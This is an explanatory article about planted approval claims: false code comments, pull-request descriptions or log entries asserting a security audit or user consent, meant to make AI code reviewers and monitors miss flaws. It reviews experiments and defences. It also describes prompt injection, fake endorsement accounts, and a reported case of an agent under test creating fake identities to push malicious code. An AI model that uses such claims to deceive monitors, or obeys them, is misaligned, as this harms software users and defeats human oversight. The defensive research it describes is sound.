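# Planted approval claims as an attack on AI monitors and reviewers

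## What a planted approval claim is and why a reviewer might believe it

A planted approval claim is a false statement of prior approval, testing, consent or general agreement that somebody puts where a reviewer will read it. For example, suppose a line of an online shop's code pastes whatever a visitor typed straight into a database query. A visitor who types database commands instead of a name can then read or change other people's records, a flaw called SQL injection. Somebody has added a comment directly above that line, falsely claiming that the application security team audited the query under a numbered ticket and found no injection risk. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, by the security practitioner Thornton (2026), opens with a similar comment and reports a test of eight models, in which such comments had no statistically significant effect on how many flaws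 the models found.

A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the false comment leaves the flaw unchanged and can only influence the reviewer who decides whether to approve the code. Until a few years ago that reviewer was a colleague, but now it is often a language model.

### What AI reviewers and AI monitors read

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges code, a document or another item and reports or acts on its verdict. The most common use is code review. On GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss their projects, anyone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, which contains the proposed change, a title and a description. Others review the pull request before the change becomes part of the project. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI took part in reviewing one in seven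 pull requests by late 2025.

The effect of an AI reviewer's verdict depends on the project's settings. GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, only leaves comments by default. Administrators can let it approve changes, a feature still in public preview, and its approval then counts toward the project's review requirement just as a teammate's would. If the project requires only one approval, a mistaken one from Copilot could be enough to meet the requirement.

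An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools. An AI monitor is an AI reviewer that watches what an agent does and can flag or block its actions. The AI company Anthropic describes a widely used monitor, built for its programming agent Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second model judges the agent's riskier actions before they run, instead of the user approving them. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

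Code reviewers usually read more than the code. According to GitHub's *Application card*, a document on how Copilot works, the system starts a review by combining the code changes, context such as the pull request's title and body, and any instructions the project has defined into one prompt for the model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) list titles, branch names, descriptions and commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to each saved change) among the inputs of two popular review tools, and note that some scanners also receive the results of earlier automated checks.

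Reviewers have good reasons to rely on the description of a code change. A change that deletes a security check looks alarming until the description explains that the check is now in another file. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that such text conveys what the developer intended, which the code alone may not show. The problem is that the person who wrote the code usually wrote the explanation too.

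A model receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Developers insert tags to mark which parts come from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far those tags determine the model's internal processing. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags.

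The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening and found that, for this model, a passage's style mattered far more than its tags. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in tags that marked it as the user's words.

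The experiment concerns who seems to be speaking, not whether a statement is true, so it does not show that a reviewer will trust a comment written in a security team's voice as much as one from the team itself. But it does mean that a reviewer's designers cannot rely on tags alone to stop the reviewer from giving a contributor's words more authority than a contributor has.

### Claims and orders

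A better-known attack on systems of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application.

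That line is an order, which is neither true nor false and works if the model obeys it. If the candidate had written that the head of department had already cleared the application, that would have been a claim. A claim works if the model gives it weight as a fact, which the model can do while still following its real instructions exactly.

The distinction matters because a defence against instructions hidden in data may not protect a model from false information. SQL injection can be reliably prevented by sending the database its commands and the visitor's text through separate channels, so that it never runs the text as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent, because internally they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. Developers train models to rank real instructions above anything in the data that looks like one,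 and they mark the data as data. Even if these measures worked perfectly and a model never obeyed a code comment, it would still have to use comments as information, because that is what they are for, so the false audit note could still mislead it.

Approval claims are also harder to spot than instructions, because code comments that mention a security review are ordinary. A comment that orders an AI to ignore a flaw has hardly any innocent explanation and will probably alarm a human who notices it. Thornton describes comments as inputs that a reviewer expects and that the model cannot verify.

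One text can contain both a planted approval claim and an instruction to the reviewer. A sample comment from Thornton's test starts with claims that a review has taken place, that there is a ticket for it, and that another system already filters the input. It ends with an instruction not to report the query as SQL injection. Without that last sentence, the comment would still be a complete planted approval claim. Mixed texts like this make experiments harder to interpret, because if a model misses the flaw, that result alone doesn't show whether the claim or the instruction caused the miss.

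### Who claims what, and where

Some planted approval claims are authority claims, which state that a trusted person, team or body has approved something, as the audit comment does. Others are consensus claims, which state that several people, or most people, have approved it. Still others state that a test passed, that a scan was clean, or that the user whose permission an action needs has already given it.

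They also differ in where they appear. A claim can be inside the item under review, as a code comment is, or in the metadata around it, such as a code change's title, description and commit message. It can also be in the logs that programs and agents write as they run, or in messages from other accounts. The location matters mostly because it determines who could have written the claim. Whoever opens a pull request controls every word of its description, but not the log from a test system they can't alter.

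The most obvious person to plant an approval claim is an outsider who contributes to a public project. Thornton's scenarios involve sources closer to the project, such as a disgruntled developer or a compromised dependency, which is outside code that the project relies on and that comes with its own comments. A newer possibility is that an agent plants the claim to cover its own action. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own messages from what their monitor reads because they foresaw that the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent under test that created fake online identities in July 2026 to press a project's maintainer to approve its malicious code.

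| Example | What it asserts | Where it sits | Who plants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment about an audit that never happened | Authority | Inside the item | An insider |
| A description reporting tests that nobody ran | A passed test | Metadata | An outsider |
| A faked entry recording a clean scan | A passed test | Logs | An insider |
| A statement that the user already agreed | User consent | Logs of the agent's session | An agent |
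| Endorsements from several invented people | Consensus | Messages from other accounts | An outsider or an agent |

It is sometimes unclear whether a case fits the definition, because the approval is real but covers less than someone takes it to cover. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent overwrites the project's recorded history. Nobody planted a claim, but the monitor found what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence" and did not check whether the approval extended to that action. An agent that then reports "the user approved this" may have honestly misread the request, and the monitor may be unable to tell that from an invented approval.

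### What a claim is worth as evidence

Should a reviewer believe any of this? Probability theory offers a way to work it out. What counts is the likelihood ratio: how often the claim appears on malicious changes, divided by how often it appears on honest ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after reading the claim = odds before × likelihood ratio

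Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 changes are malicious, and that 30% of malicious changes and 30% of honest ones come with a note about a security review. The note then appears on 30 malicious changes and 2,970 honest ones. Of these 3,000 changes, 1% are malicious, the same share as among all changes. Because the note is equally common in both groups, seeing it should not change the reviewer's estimate of how likely the change is to be malicious.

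Now suppose malicious authors include the note on 60% of their changes, while honest authors still include it on 30% of theirs. The ratio is 2, so the odds that a change with the note is malicious double from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. Of the 3,030 changes with the note, 60 are malicious, or just under 2%. Although the note is meant to reassure the reviewer, it makes the change about twice as likely to be malicious, but the change is still very probably honest.

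The note lowers suspicion only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that honest authors write it at a higher rate than malicious ones. If malicious authors wrote it 3% of the time and honest authors 30%, the odds would drop to 1 to 990, and the note would be strong evidence of honesty. But malicious authors can easily type the sentence too. Once reviewers relax on seeing it, malicious authors have a reason to add it more often, until it appears on their changes as often as on anyone else's and the ratio reaches 1. An attacker facing a careful reviewer would want to stop there, because using the note any more often would make it raise suspicion.

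An approval claim that anyone can write is not by itself a reason for less suspicion if an attacker can learn the reviewer's habits. Real attackers may often be lazy, so in past data the claim might well be more common in honest work. But that pattern would hold only until reviewers relied on it, because attackers could then add the claim too.

The ticket number in the comment does not make the claim more credible, since anyone can type a ticket number. But if the reviewer looks up the ticket and finds a record of the audit in a system the author could not have edited, that record is evidence for the claim and should make the reviewer more confident in it.

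A claim that several people approved a change seems more convincing than a claim that one person did, and it is stronger evidence if the approvals are real and independent. Suppose an endorsement from a real, unconnected colleague is half as common on malicious changes as on honest ones. Five independent endorsements would then be 1/32 as common on malicious changes as on honest ones. But five endorsements from accounts the author created are no more evidence than a single statement from the author.

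A reviewer might believe a planted claim partly because most approval claims are probably true. The calculation above is about malice, but most flaws in software are accidents, and an honest author's note that a colleague has checked a query is weak evidence that the query is sound. A model trained on large amounts of ordinary code and conversation may have learned that connection. Thornton suggests that training could also have the opposite effect, because real projects are full of comments that no longer match the code beneath them, and a model that has seen millions of these may have learned to trust the code first. Finding out which tendency is stronger in a given model requires testing it.

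### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Measuring how a planted approval claim affects a reviewer takes three rates. The detection rate is the share of flawed or dangerous items that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is the share of those items that it lets through, so the two rates add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 changes are malicious. A reviewer that flags 90 of those 100 has a detection rate of 90% and a miss rate of 10%. If it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest changes, its false alarm rate is 5%. Even at 5%, fewer than one in six of its flags is correct, and the people who read the flags may soon tire of them.

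A planted approval claim succeeds when it raises the reviewer's miss rate. To isolate this effect, Thornton compared each model's results on the same code with and without the false comment. The miss rate alone doesn't show how good a reviewer is, because a reviewer could get it to zero by flagging everything. Anthropic notes that misses and false alarms trade off in practice, because a monitor told to block whenever in doubt stops more harmless actions as well as more dangerous ones.

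Shahriar and colleagues found that reassuring or alarming context moves models along the same trade-off. They gave eight models identical code and changed only the accompanying context. One comparison described the author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, and another said an earlier analysis had found the code either safe or vulnerable. All eight models shifted their verdicts. The researchers' measure of the gap between verdicts under the two versions averaged 18.4% for the author's standing and 23.5% for the earlier result, although some models moved in the unexpected direction.

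Detection and false alarms rose and fell together, by nearly equal amounts, while the share of flags that were correct hardly changed. Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not identify the actual flaw. The context changed how readily the models raised flags, but had little effect on their ability to tell bad code from good. A reassuring claim that makes an AI reviewer miss more flaws will therefore tend to reduce its false alarms too. Since developers complain about false alarms and seldom hear of misses, the team running the reviewer could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

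## A test of false "security approved" comments on eight models

Thornton's experiment measures only one side of that trade-off. Every program in it contains a flaw, so the results show how many flaws a model misses when a comment calls the code secure, but not how many harmless programs it flags. Thornton published the study in February 2026, also under the title *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers*. None of the eight models showed a significant effect, which is good news for anyone who relies on an AI reviewer. However, the experiment would probably have missed a small effect, and later studies with other designs found larger ones.

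### One hundred programs with one flaw each

Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, and put exactly one known flaw in each. Most are 15 to 60 lines long. The flaws cover 91 types, including SQL injection, weak cryptography and race conditions, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Thornton also ran static analysis tools, which look for known flaw patterns without running the code, on every program and confirmed that such tools could detect each flaw.

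The programs came in several versions with identical code and different comments. One version had no comments. Others had truthful comments that warned of the flaw, neutral comments that ignored security, or misleading comments that misdescribed the code, such as a claim that a database query used a safe method when it did not. The main test used false approval comments. These include the sample described earlier, which ends with an order not to report the flaw, so the test covers claims and orders together. For the first 30 programs, Thornton also wrote three sets of more elaborate comments, one of which faked whole review records with named reviewers and a formal sign-off.

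Five of the models were commercial and three were open models that Thornton ran locally. The open models reviewed only the bare code and the code with false approval comments. The commercial models reviewed every version, under up to three sets of instructions. Of the 9,366 evaluations, 417 failed, mostly because Perplexity's service was unstable. A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained at least one word or phrase from a list of keywords for that flaw.

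### Detections lost and gained

The table gives Thornton's results under the standard instructions. A lost detection is a flaw that the model found in the bare code but missed when the false approval comments were added. A gained detection is the reverse.

| Model | Detection rate, no comments | Detection rate, false approval comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
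| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Together, the eight models lost 48 detections and gained 53. The weaker open models could have been misled the most, since they were already uncertain about many flaws, but their losses and gains also nearly cancelled out.

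The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which suits experiments that measure the same items twice. Programs on which the model did equally well both times drop out of the calculation, because they give no hint of whether the comments helped or hurt. Only the changed verdicts count. If the comments had no effect, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the changes in the experiment did. In the form that Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give for it:

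p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of changed verdicts, m is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. When the two counts are equal, p is 1.

DeepSeek Chat lost one detection and gained five, so n is 6 and m is 1. If each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, six changes can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. One of those has no losses and six have exactly one, which makes 7 out of 64, or 0.109. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.219. A split at least this uneven would turn up more than one time in five even if the comments had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant only below one in twenty. DeepSeek's p-value was the lowest of the eight, and its detections rose, which is the opposite of what an attacker would want.

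Fagerland and colleagues recommend against the exact test because it is too cautious. At a 5% threshold, a test can raise false alarms in up to 5% of experiments where there is no effect. In their calculations the exact test rarely did so in more than 3%, and this caution makes it miss more real effects. They prefer the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. That lowers p from 0.219 to 0.125 for DeepSeek Chat and from 0.453 to 0.289 for Sonar Pro. Neither is close to 0.05, so the choice of test does not explain Thornton's result.

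### How large an effect the experiment could have found

The number of programs matters more. With the exact test, a model has to lose at least six detections and gain none before p falls below 0.05. If false approval comments made a model miss five more flaws in every hundred and changed nothing else, an experiment with 100 programs would produce six or more losses only about 38% of the time. If they made it miss ten more, that figure would be about 94%. Thornton's data therefore make a ten-point effect on any one of the fully tested models unlikely, but the experiment would probably have missed a five-point effect, the size Thornton considers important in practice. Sonar Pro, with only 75 complete pairs, fell by four points.

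Thornton ran each condition once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers. Llama's verdict changed on 23 of the 100 programs, although its detection rate moved by only one percentage point. Without a second run on the same text, it is unclear how many of those 23 changes were due to the comments rather than randomness. Thornton argues that the strongest models answer almost identically every time. That may be true of Claude, which changed only one verdict, but it is an assumption for the others.

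The keyword scoring could also hide misses. A false comment often names the flaw it denies. If a model repeats the comment approvingly, writing that the team has ruled out SQL injection, its answer contains the keyword and counts as a detection. Thornton replies that the same keyword lists apply to both versions of each program, so any bias cancels out. That is true of bias from unusual phrasing, which can occur in answers about either version, but not of bias from echoing, because the bare code has no comment to echo. Thornton checked 74 answers from two models and found one such echo among the 14 about the elaborate comments. With so few answers, the true rate could be from zero to about 21%.

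The truthful comments stated what was wrong with the code, and the score required only a keyword, yet they raised the commercial models' detection rates by three points at most. This is partly because these models had little room to improve. But they still missed several flaws that had a written warning beside them, which fits Thornton's view that the models judge the code and give comments little weight. The misleading comments, which misdescribed the code instead of claiming approval, had a small but more consistent effect. All five commercial models scored one to four points lower with them than with bare code. These drops could be chance, but a specific false statement about what the code does may influence a model more than a general assurance that somebody reviewed it.

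The elaborate comments made almost no difference to detection when compared with bare code on the same 30 programs. The overall detection rates were 2 to 11 points higher with these comments than on bare code, but Thornton traced most of that gap to the choice of programs. The elaborate comments were tested on the first 30 programs, which contain no Java, the language in which the models did worst. Without any comments, the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these programs, against 90.5% in the other 70. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini found all 30 flaws both in bare code and under the faked review records. This is the study's purest test of an authority claim, but it used flaws that these models find every time, so it cannot show what such a claim does when a model is unsure.

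False claims may mislead models mainly when the models are already unsure. Shahriar and colleagues compared flaws that a model can recognise from a familiar pattern with flaws that require it to reason about what the program does over time. An earlier analysis result, labelled either safe or vulnerable, shifted detection by an average of 12.6 points for the first kind and 19.7 points for the second. Thornton's programs are short and were selected so that rule-based tools can find every flaw, so their flaws are probably mostly of the first kind. Only one program misled several models with the same false comment. Three models missed its Java authorization flaw, which depends on several steps working together.

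Thornton concludes that hard flaws are a bigger danger than false comments, because models miss them with or without the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check that leaks secret information through the time it takes, and three missed a race condition. The comparison holds for the programs tested, but Thornton does not extend it to real projects, which have longer files, several flaws at once and dependencies between files. Thornton is the sole author, works in security, has an address at the firm perfecXion.ai, and both wrote the programs and judged the outcome. Nothing suggests bias, but a second team writing its own comments would be a stronger test than more runs with Thornton's.

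Thornton never revised the comments in response to a model's answers. *ALIBI*, a July 2026 study by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, found that AI vulnerability detectors are highly vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who revise their attempts. Thornton's reassuring result therefore holds only for fixed comments.

### Four defences and a missing baseline

Thornton also tried four defences on Claude, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5.2 and Sonar Pro, in another 4,646 evaluations. The first removes all comments before the model reads the code. The second has the model read the code twice, with and without comments, and reports a flaw if either reading finds it. The third runs static analysis first and gives the model the resulting warnings to verify. The fourth scans the comments for suspicious phrases and warns the model about them.

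| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Remove comments | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Read with and without comments | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Add static analysis warnings | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Flag suspicious comments | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% |

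Thornton ranks the defences partly by recovery, the share of missed flaws that the model finds once a defence is added. Of the 57 flaws missed without a defence, static analysis recovered 27 (47%), double reading 20 (35%), comment removal 17 (30%) and flagging suspicious comments none.

The number 57 is hard to reconcile with the main results. With false approval comments and no defence, Claude missed 6 flaws, DeepSeek Chat missed 7, GPT-5.2 missed 8 and Sonar Pro missed 6, for a total of 27. Gemini's 8 would bring the total to 35, but Thornton did not test the defences on Gemini.

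The defence results suggest where the 57 came from. The 4,646 evaluations work out at about 290 for each model under each defence, and every single-model rate in the four defence rows matches a whole number out of 290. On that basis, the four models missed 9, 21, 9 and 18 flaws under the comment-flagging defence, a total of 57. It looks as though Thornton measured recovery against these misses instead of the misses without any defence. That would also explain why flagging recovered nothing, since the baseline would contain only flaws that flagging had missed. Thornton reads the zero as proof that deception did not cause the misses, but if this reconstruction is right, the zero is an artefact of the baseline and the other recovery rates do not measure what they appear to.

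The detection rates also need correcting. The undefended row covers each of the 100 programs once. A total of 290 most likely comes from two full sets of 100 plus the three elaborate sets of 30, and those 30 programs are easier. Based on Thornton's other figures, the undefended rate on that mixture would be about 94% for Claude, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5.2, compared with 93% in the table. This reduces the gain from static analysis from about four points to about three.

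#### Static analysis as a cross-check

A contributor's comment cannot change what a rule-based tool finds in the code, which gives static analysis a clear advantage as a source of evidence. But Thornton's test was favorable to static analysis, because Thornton had confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw, and every program contained one. The model never had to find a flaw that the tools had missed or reject a false warning about a harmless program. The warnings also named the suspected flaw and its line, so a model that repeated the warning would have been credited with a detection even if it then dismissed the warning.

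Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested static analysis notes under conditions closer to real use. They took C and C++ functions from real projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, so that a model gained nothing by flagging everything. True notes from an analyser raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in the two models given this test, a difference that could easily be chance. The notes listed which safety checks protected each operation and which did not, but they did not name a flaw, which may partly explain why the result differs from Thornton's.

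OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives a reason to expect limited help from static analysis. OpenAI designed its security reviewer to start from the project itself, not from a static analysis report, because it thinks the hardest flaws arise when code appears to enforce a security check that doesn't guarantee what it should. A tool that looks for missing checks may find nothing wrong in such code. Static analysis takes little compute and is still worth running, but a real project should probably expect less from it than Thornton's 96.9%.

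#### Why removing comments seemed to hurt

Thornton advises against removing comments to keep models from believing false ones, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate was 93% with the false comments and 89% after they were removed. Thornton attributes this to weaker models' dependence on comments for helpful context.

But removing the comments leaves the same bare code on which DeepSeek had scored 89% in the main experiment. The supposed harm is the earlier four-point difference, which had a p-value of 0.219, measured in the opposite direction. The comments that the defence removed were also the planted ones, so any helpful context in them came from the attacker.

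A comment denying an SQL injection may help the model find one, because it names the flaw and indicates where to look. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) reports a similar effect with real comments, in software that moves assets between blockchains. The original comments improved the diagnosis of planted flaws in all six model configurations, but mostly in scenarios where the comments gave clues about the flaw. The models may have taken their diagnoses from the comments.

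Sonar Pro found 96.1% of the flaws in bare code in the main experiment but 91.0% after comment removal, although neither version contained a comment. That drop is larger than any the false approval comments caused in any model. The mix of programs differed, and many of Sonar Pro's first calls had failed, but such swings make a four-point difference in another model poor grounds for rejecting a defence.

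Research on code repair gives better evidence that removing comments has a drawback. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that one model trained on commented code produced exactly the developer's fix in 12.8% of cases when the code it had to fix included comments, and in 5.1% when it didn't. A reviewer checking whether code does what the developer intended may need honest comments too. In Thornton's data, though, neutral comments raised or lowered the commercial models' detection rates by no more than about two points.

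Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends removing comments. The company, which runs other people's programs on its network, took 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and added fixed notices declaring the code safe. Some cheaper models then missed many more of the scripts, while others sometimes became more suspicious. Removal suits a service that screens strangers' scripts for abuse, which loses little by discarding their comments. A team reviewing its colleagues' work would lose more, so the double reading suits it better, because the team could keep the comments without depending on them. Thornton's 96.1% for the double reading does not prove that the method resists deception, because any model given two attempts will find more flaws than with one, and will usually raise more false alarms.

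#### Telling the model to distrust comments

Thornton also changed the instructions. Under the standard instructions, false approval comments caused the commercial models to lose 14 detections. When told to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the code that runs, the models lost 4. They lost 10 when told to list where data enters the program, list where it ends up and trace the paths between. Thornton suspects that this fixed procedure kept models from noticing flaws it did not cover, such as race conditions.

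According to Thornton, the warning recovered 43% of all the flaws that the models had missed under the false comments. This matches 15 out of 35, the total for five commercial models in the main table, which is another sign that the 57 comes from somewhere else. The warning is easy to add, but a model told to be suspicious may simply flag more of everything. The test included no harmless programs, so Thornton could not have detected a rise in false alarms.

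### When the assurance seems to come from a tool

Later studies changed the design instead of repeating it, and some found that false reassurance worked much better when it was presented as a test result. Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated security analysis had marked the code safe. On 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples, this lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by about 12 percentage points compared with neutral instructions, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. A vaguer statement that the code had passed its checks lowered Claude's rate by only 2.3 points. The study used samples from real projects, and more than four times as many as Thornton's test, so effects of this size are easier to detect.

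In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported a test that used specific false statements. Eleven model configurations, most of them newer than Thornton's, audited functions together with notes from a static analysis tool. In some cases, the researchers replaced a true warning with a false assurance that the missing safety check was on a particular line. The model could have disproved this by reading that line.

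DeepSeek's model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. With the false assurances, it missed ten functions it had detected with the true notes and detected one it had missed (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.012). In Thornton's test of a model with the same service name about eight months earlier, the model lost one detection and gained five (p = 0.219). Liu and Gao also tested seven models that they had not used to form their hypothesis, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

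Liu and Gao also planted the opposite error, telling models that a repaired function still lacked its check. These false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. Models usually answered a false alarm by finding the check in the code and pointing it out, but they were more likely to accept a false assurance and turn to something else. DeepSeek's model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked outright to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances, so it could mostly tell that an assurance was false but often did not check.

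This does not contradict Thornton's result. A code comment comes from whoever wrote the code, whereas Liu and Gao presented the notes as the output of an analysis tool and told the models that the analysis was exact for the function in question, so some trust was reasonable. The functions were also harder than Thornton's programs, so more verdicts were uncertain. The lesson for designers of AI reviewers is to be careful about which results the prompt presents as trusted. Static analysis warnings seem fairly safe to include, since models tend to check them, but a report that the code is clean can do real damage if it is wrong, out of date or forged.

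Liu and Gao tested both removing claims and warning about them. Relabelling each assurance as something the model still had to verify initially raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On functions the researchers had not used to choose the method, detection rose from 38% to 45%, which was no longer a significant improvement. This is a reason for caution about Thornton's untrusted-comments instruction, which nobody tested on a second set of programs. Deleting all assurances did not improve detection when they were false, and reduced it by 10 percentage points when they were true.

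Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. One call to the model compares every claim with the code, and a second call audits the code with a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On functions set aside for a final test, this raised detection by DeepSeek's model under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. For Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, the only other model in the final test, the improvement from 78% to 84% was not significant. In development, withholding the refuted claims had helped about half as much as showing them with a warning. The method doubles the number of calls, and it works only on claims that can be checked against the code. A model can check whether line 12 contains a safety check, for example, but it can't tell from the code whether a security team met and approved it.

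## How a pull request's description changes what a model finds

A model that cannot check whether a review took place must still decide how much weight to give a claim that it did. In March 2026, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and Spinellis reported an experiment in which such a claim cut one model's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. *When AI Agrees Too Much*, by the same four researchers (now listed as Alexopoulos and colleagues), adds newer models and further tests. Spinellis (2026) announced in October that they will present it at the 2027 International Conference on Software Engineering.

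Much of the drop to 3.6% comes from a model that had been flagging nearly every file and then stopped. The claim was also in the reviewer's instructions, where an outside contributor normally can't write. Later tests put false claims in actual pull request descriptions, so they give a better idea of what a contributor can achieve.

### One file, five requests

The researchers took 250 pairs of files from open-source projects. Each pair was a file with a publicly recorded vulnerability and the same file after its developers fixed it. Three of the vulnerable files contained only an error message, which left 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files. The flaws were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser), and reading or writing outside a memory buffer. They were probably harder to find than the flaws in Thornton's short programs. The median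 file had 707 lines, and the median fix changed five of them.

Each model reviewed every file five times, with the same task and answer format but a different opening sentence each time. In the neutral version, the researchers only asked for a review. In two versions they raised suspicion, either by saying that there might be a security issue or by asserting that the file contained a particular type of flaw. In the other two they offered reassurance. In the weaker of these, they said they believed the code was secure. In the stronger, they said a review had already found the code free of a named type of flaw, and they asked the model to confirm this. The model had to answer yes or no on whether the file was vulnerable, then give a line number and an explanation.

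The March version covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which all date from 2024. The later version added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the neutral request with the stronger reassurance.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, reassured | Fall (points) | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, reassured |
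|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 93.5 | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 59.9 | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 42.9 | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 21.9 | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 6.9 | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Every drop except Opus 4.5's is statistically significant. The weaker reassurance lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's detection rate by 53.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 23.1, but the other four models' rates fell by less than two points each.

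Suggesting that a patched file contained a particular flaw had a much smaller effect in the other direction. It raised false alarms by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 2.4 for DeepSeek V3, 3.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 13.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A ceiling on false alarms could account for much of the difference, so the results may not mean that models are easier to reassure than to alarm. GPT-4o-mini already flagged 96.8% of the patched files under the neutral request, so its false alarm rate could not have risen by more than 3.2 points. The largest increase was for Haiku, which had the most room to rise.

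### Flagging a file without finding its flaw

Under the neutral request, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the patched ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 97.2 divided by 96.8, or about 1.004, so a flag from this model should barely change a developer's estimate of the chance that a file is vulnerable. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both groups. The two models therefore provided little useful detection that a false claim could reduce.

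The reassurance lowered both detections and false alarms, but the gap between the two rates widened in all six models. For Sonnet 4.5, it grew from less than 2 points to more than 20. By this measure, the model was better at distinguishing vulnerable files from patched ones when given the reassurance, even though the reassurance was false for the vulnerable files.

The wording of the request probably explains this. The neutral request covered any vulnerability, and a model may find several things to complain about in a 700-line file. The stronger reassurance named one type of flaw and asked the model to confirm its absence. A model that then dropped an unrelated complaint was answering the narrower question correctly, but if the file was vulnerable, the experiment counted this as a lost detection. A neutral question about the same type of flaw would have separated the effect of the claim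 from the effect of the narrower question, but none of the five requests included one.

Some alerts counted as false alarms pointed to real bugs unrelated to the recorded vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 alerts on patched files and judged 181 of them wrong and the rest right. For Opus 4.5, real bugs made up 57.5% of the alerts they examined, so its actual false alarm rate is well below the 88% in the table.

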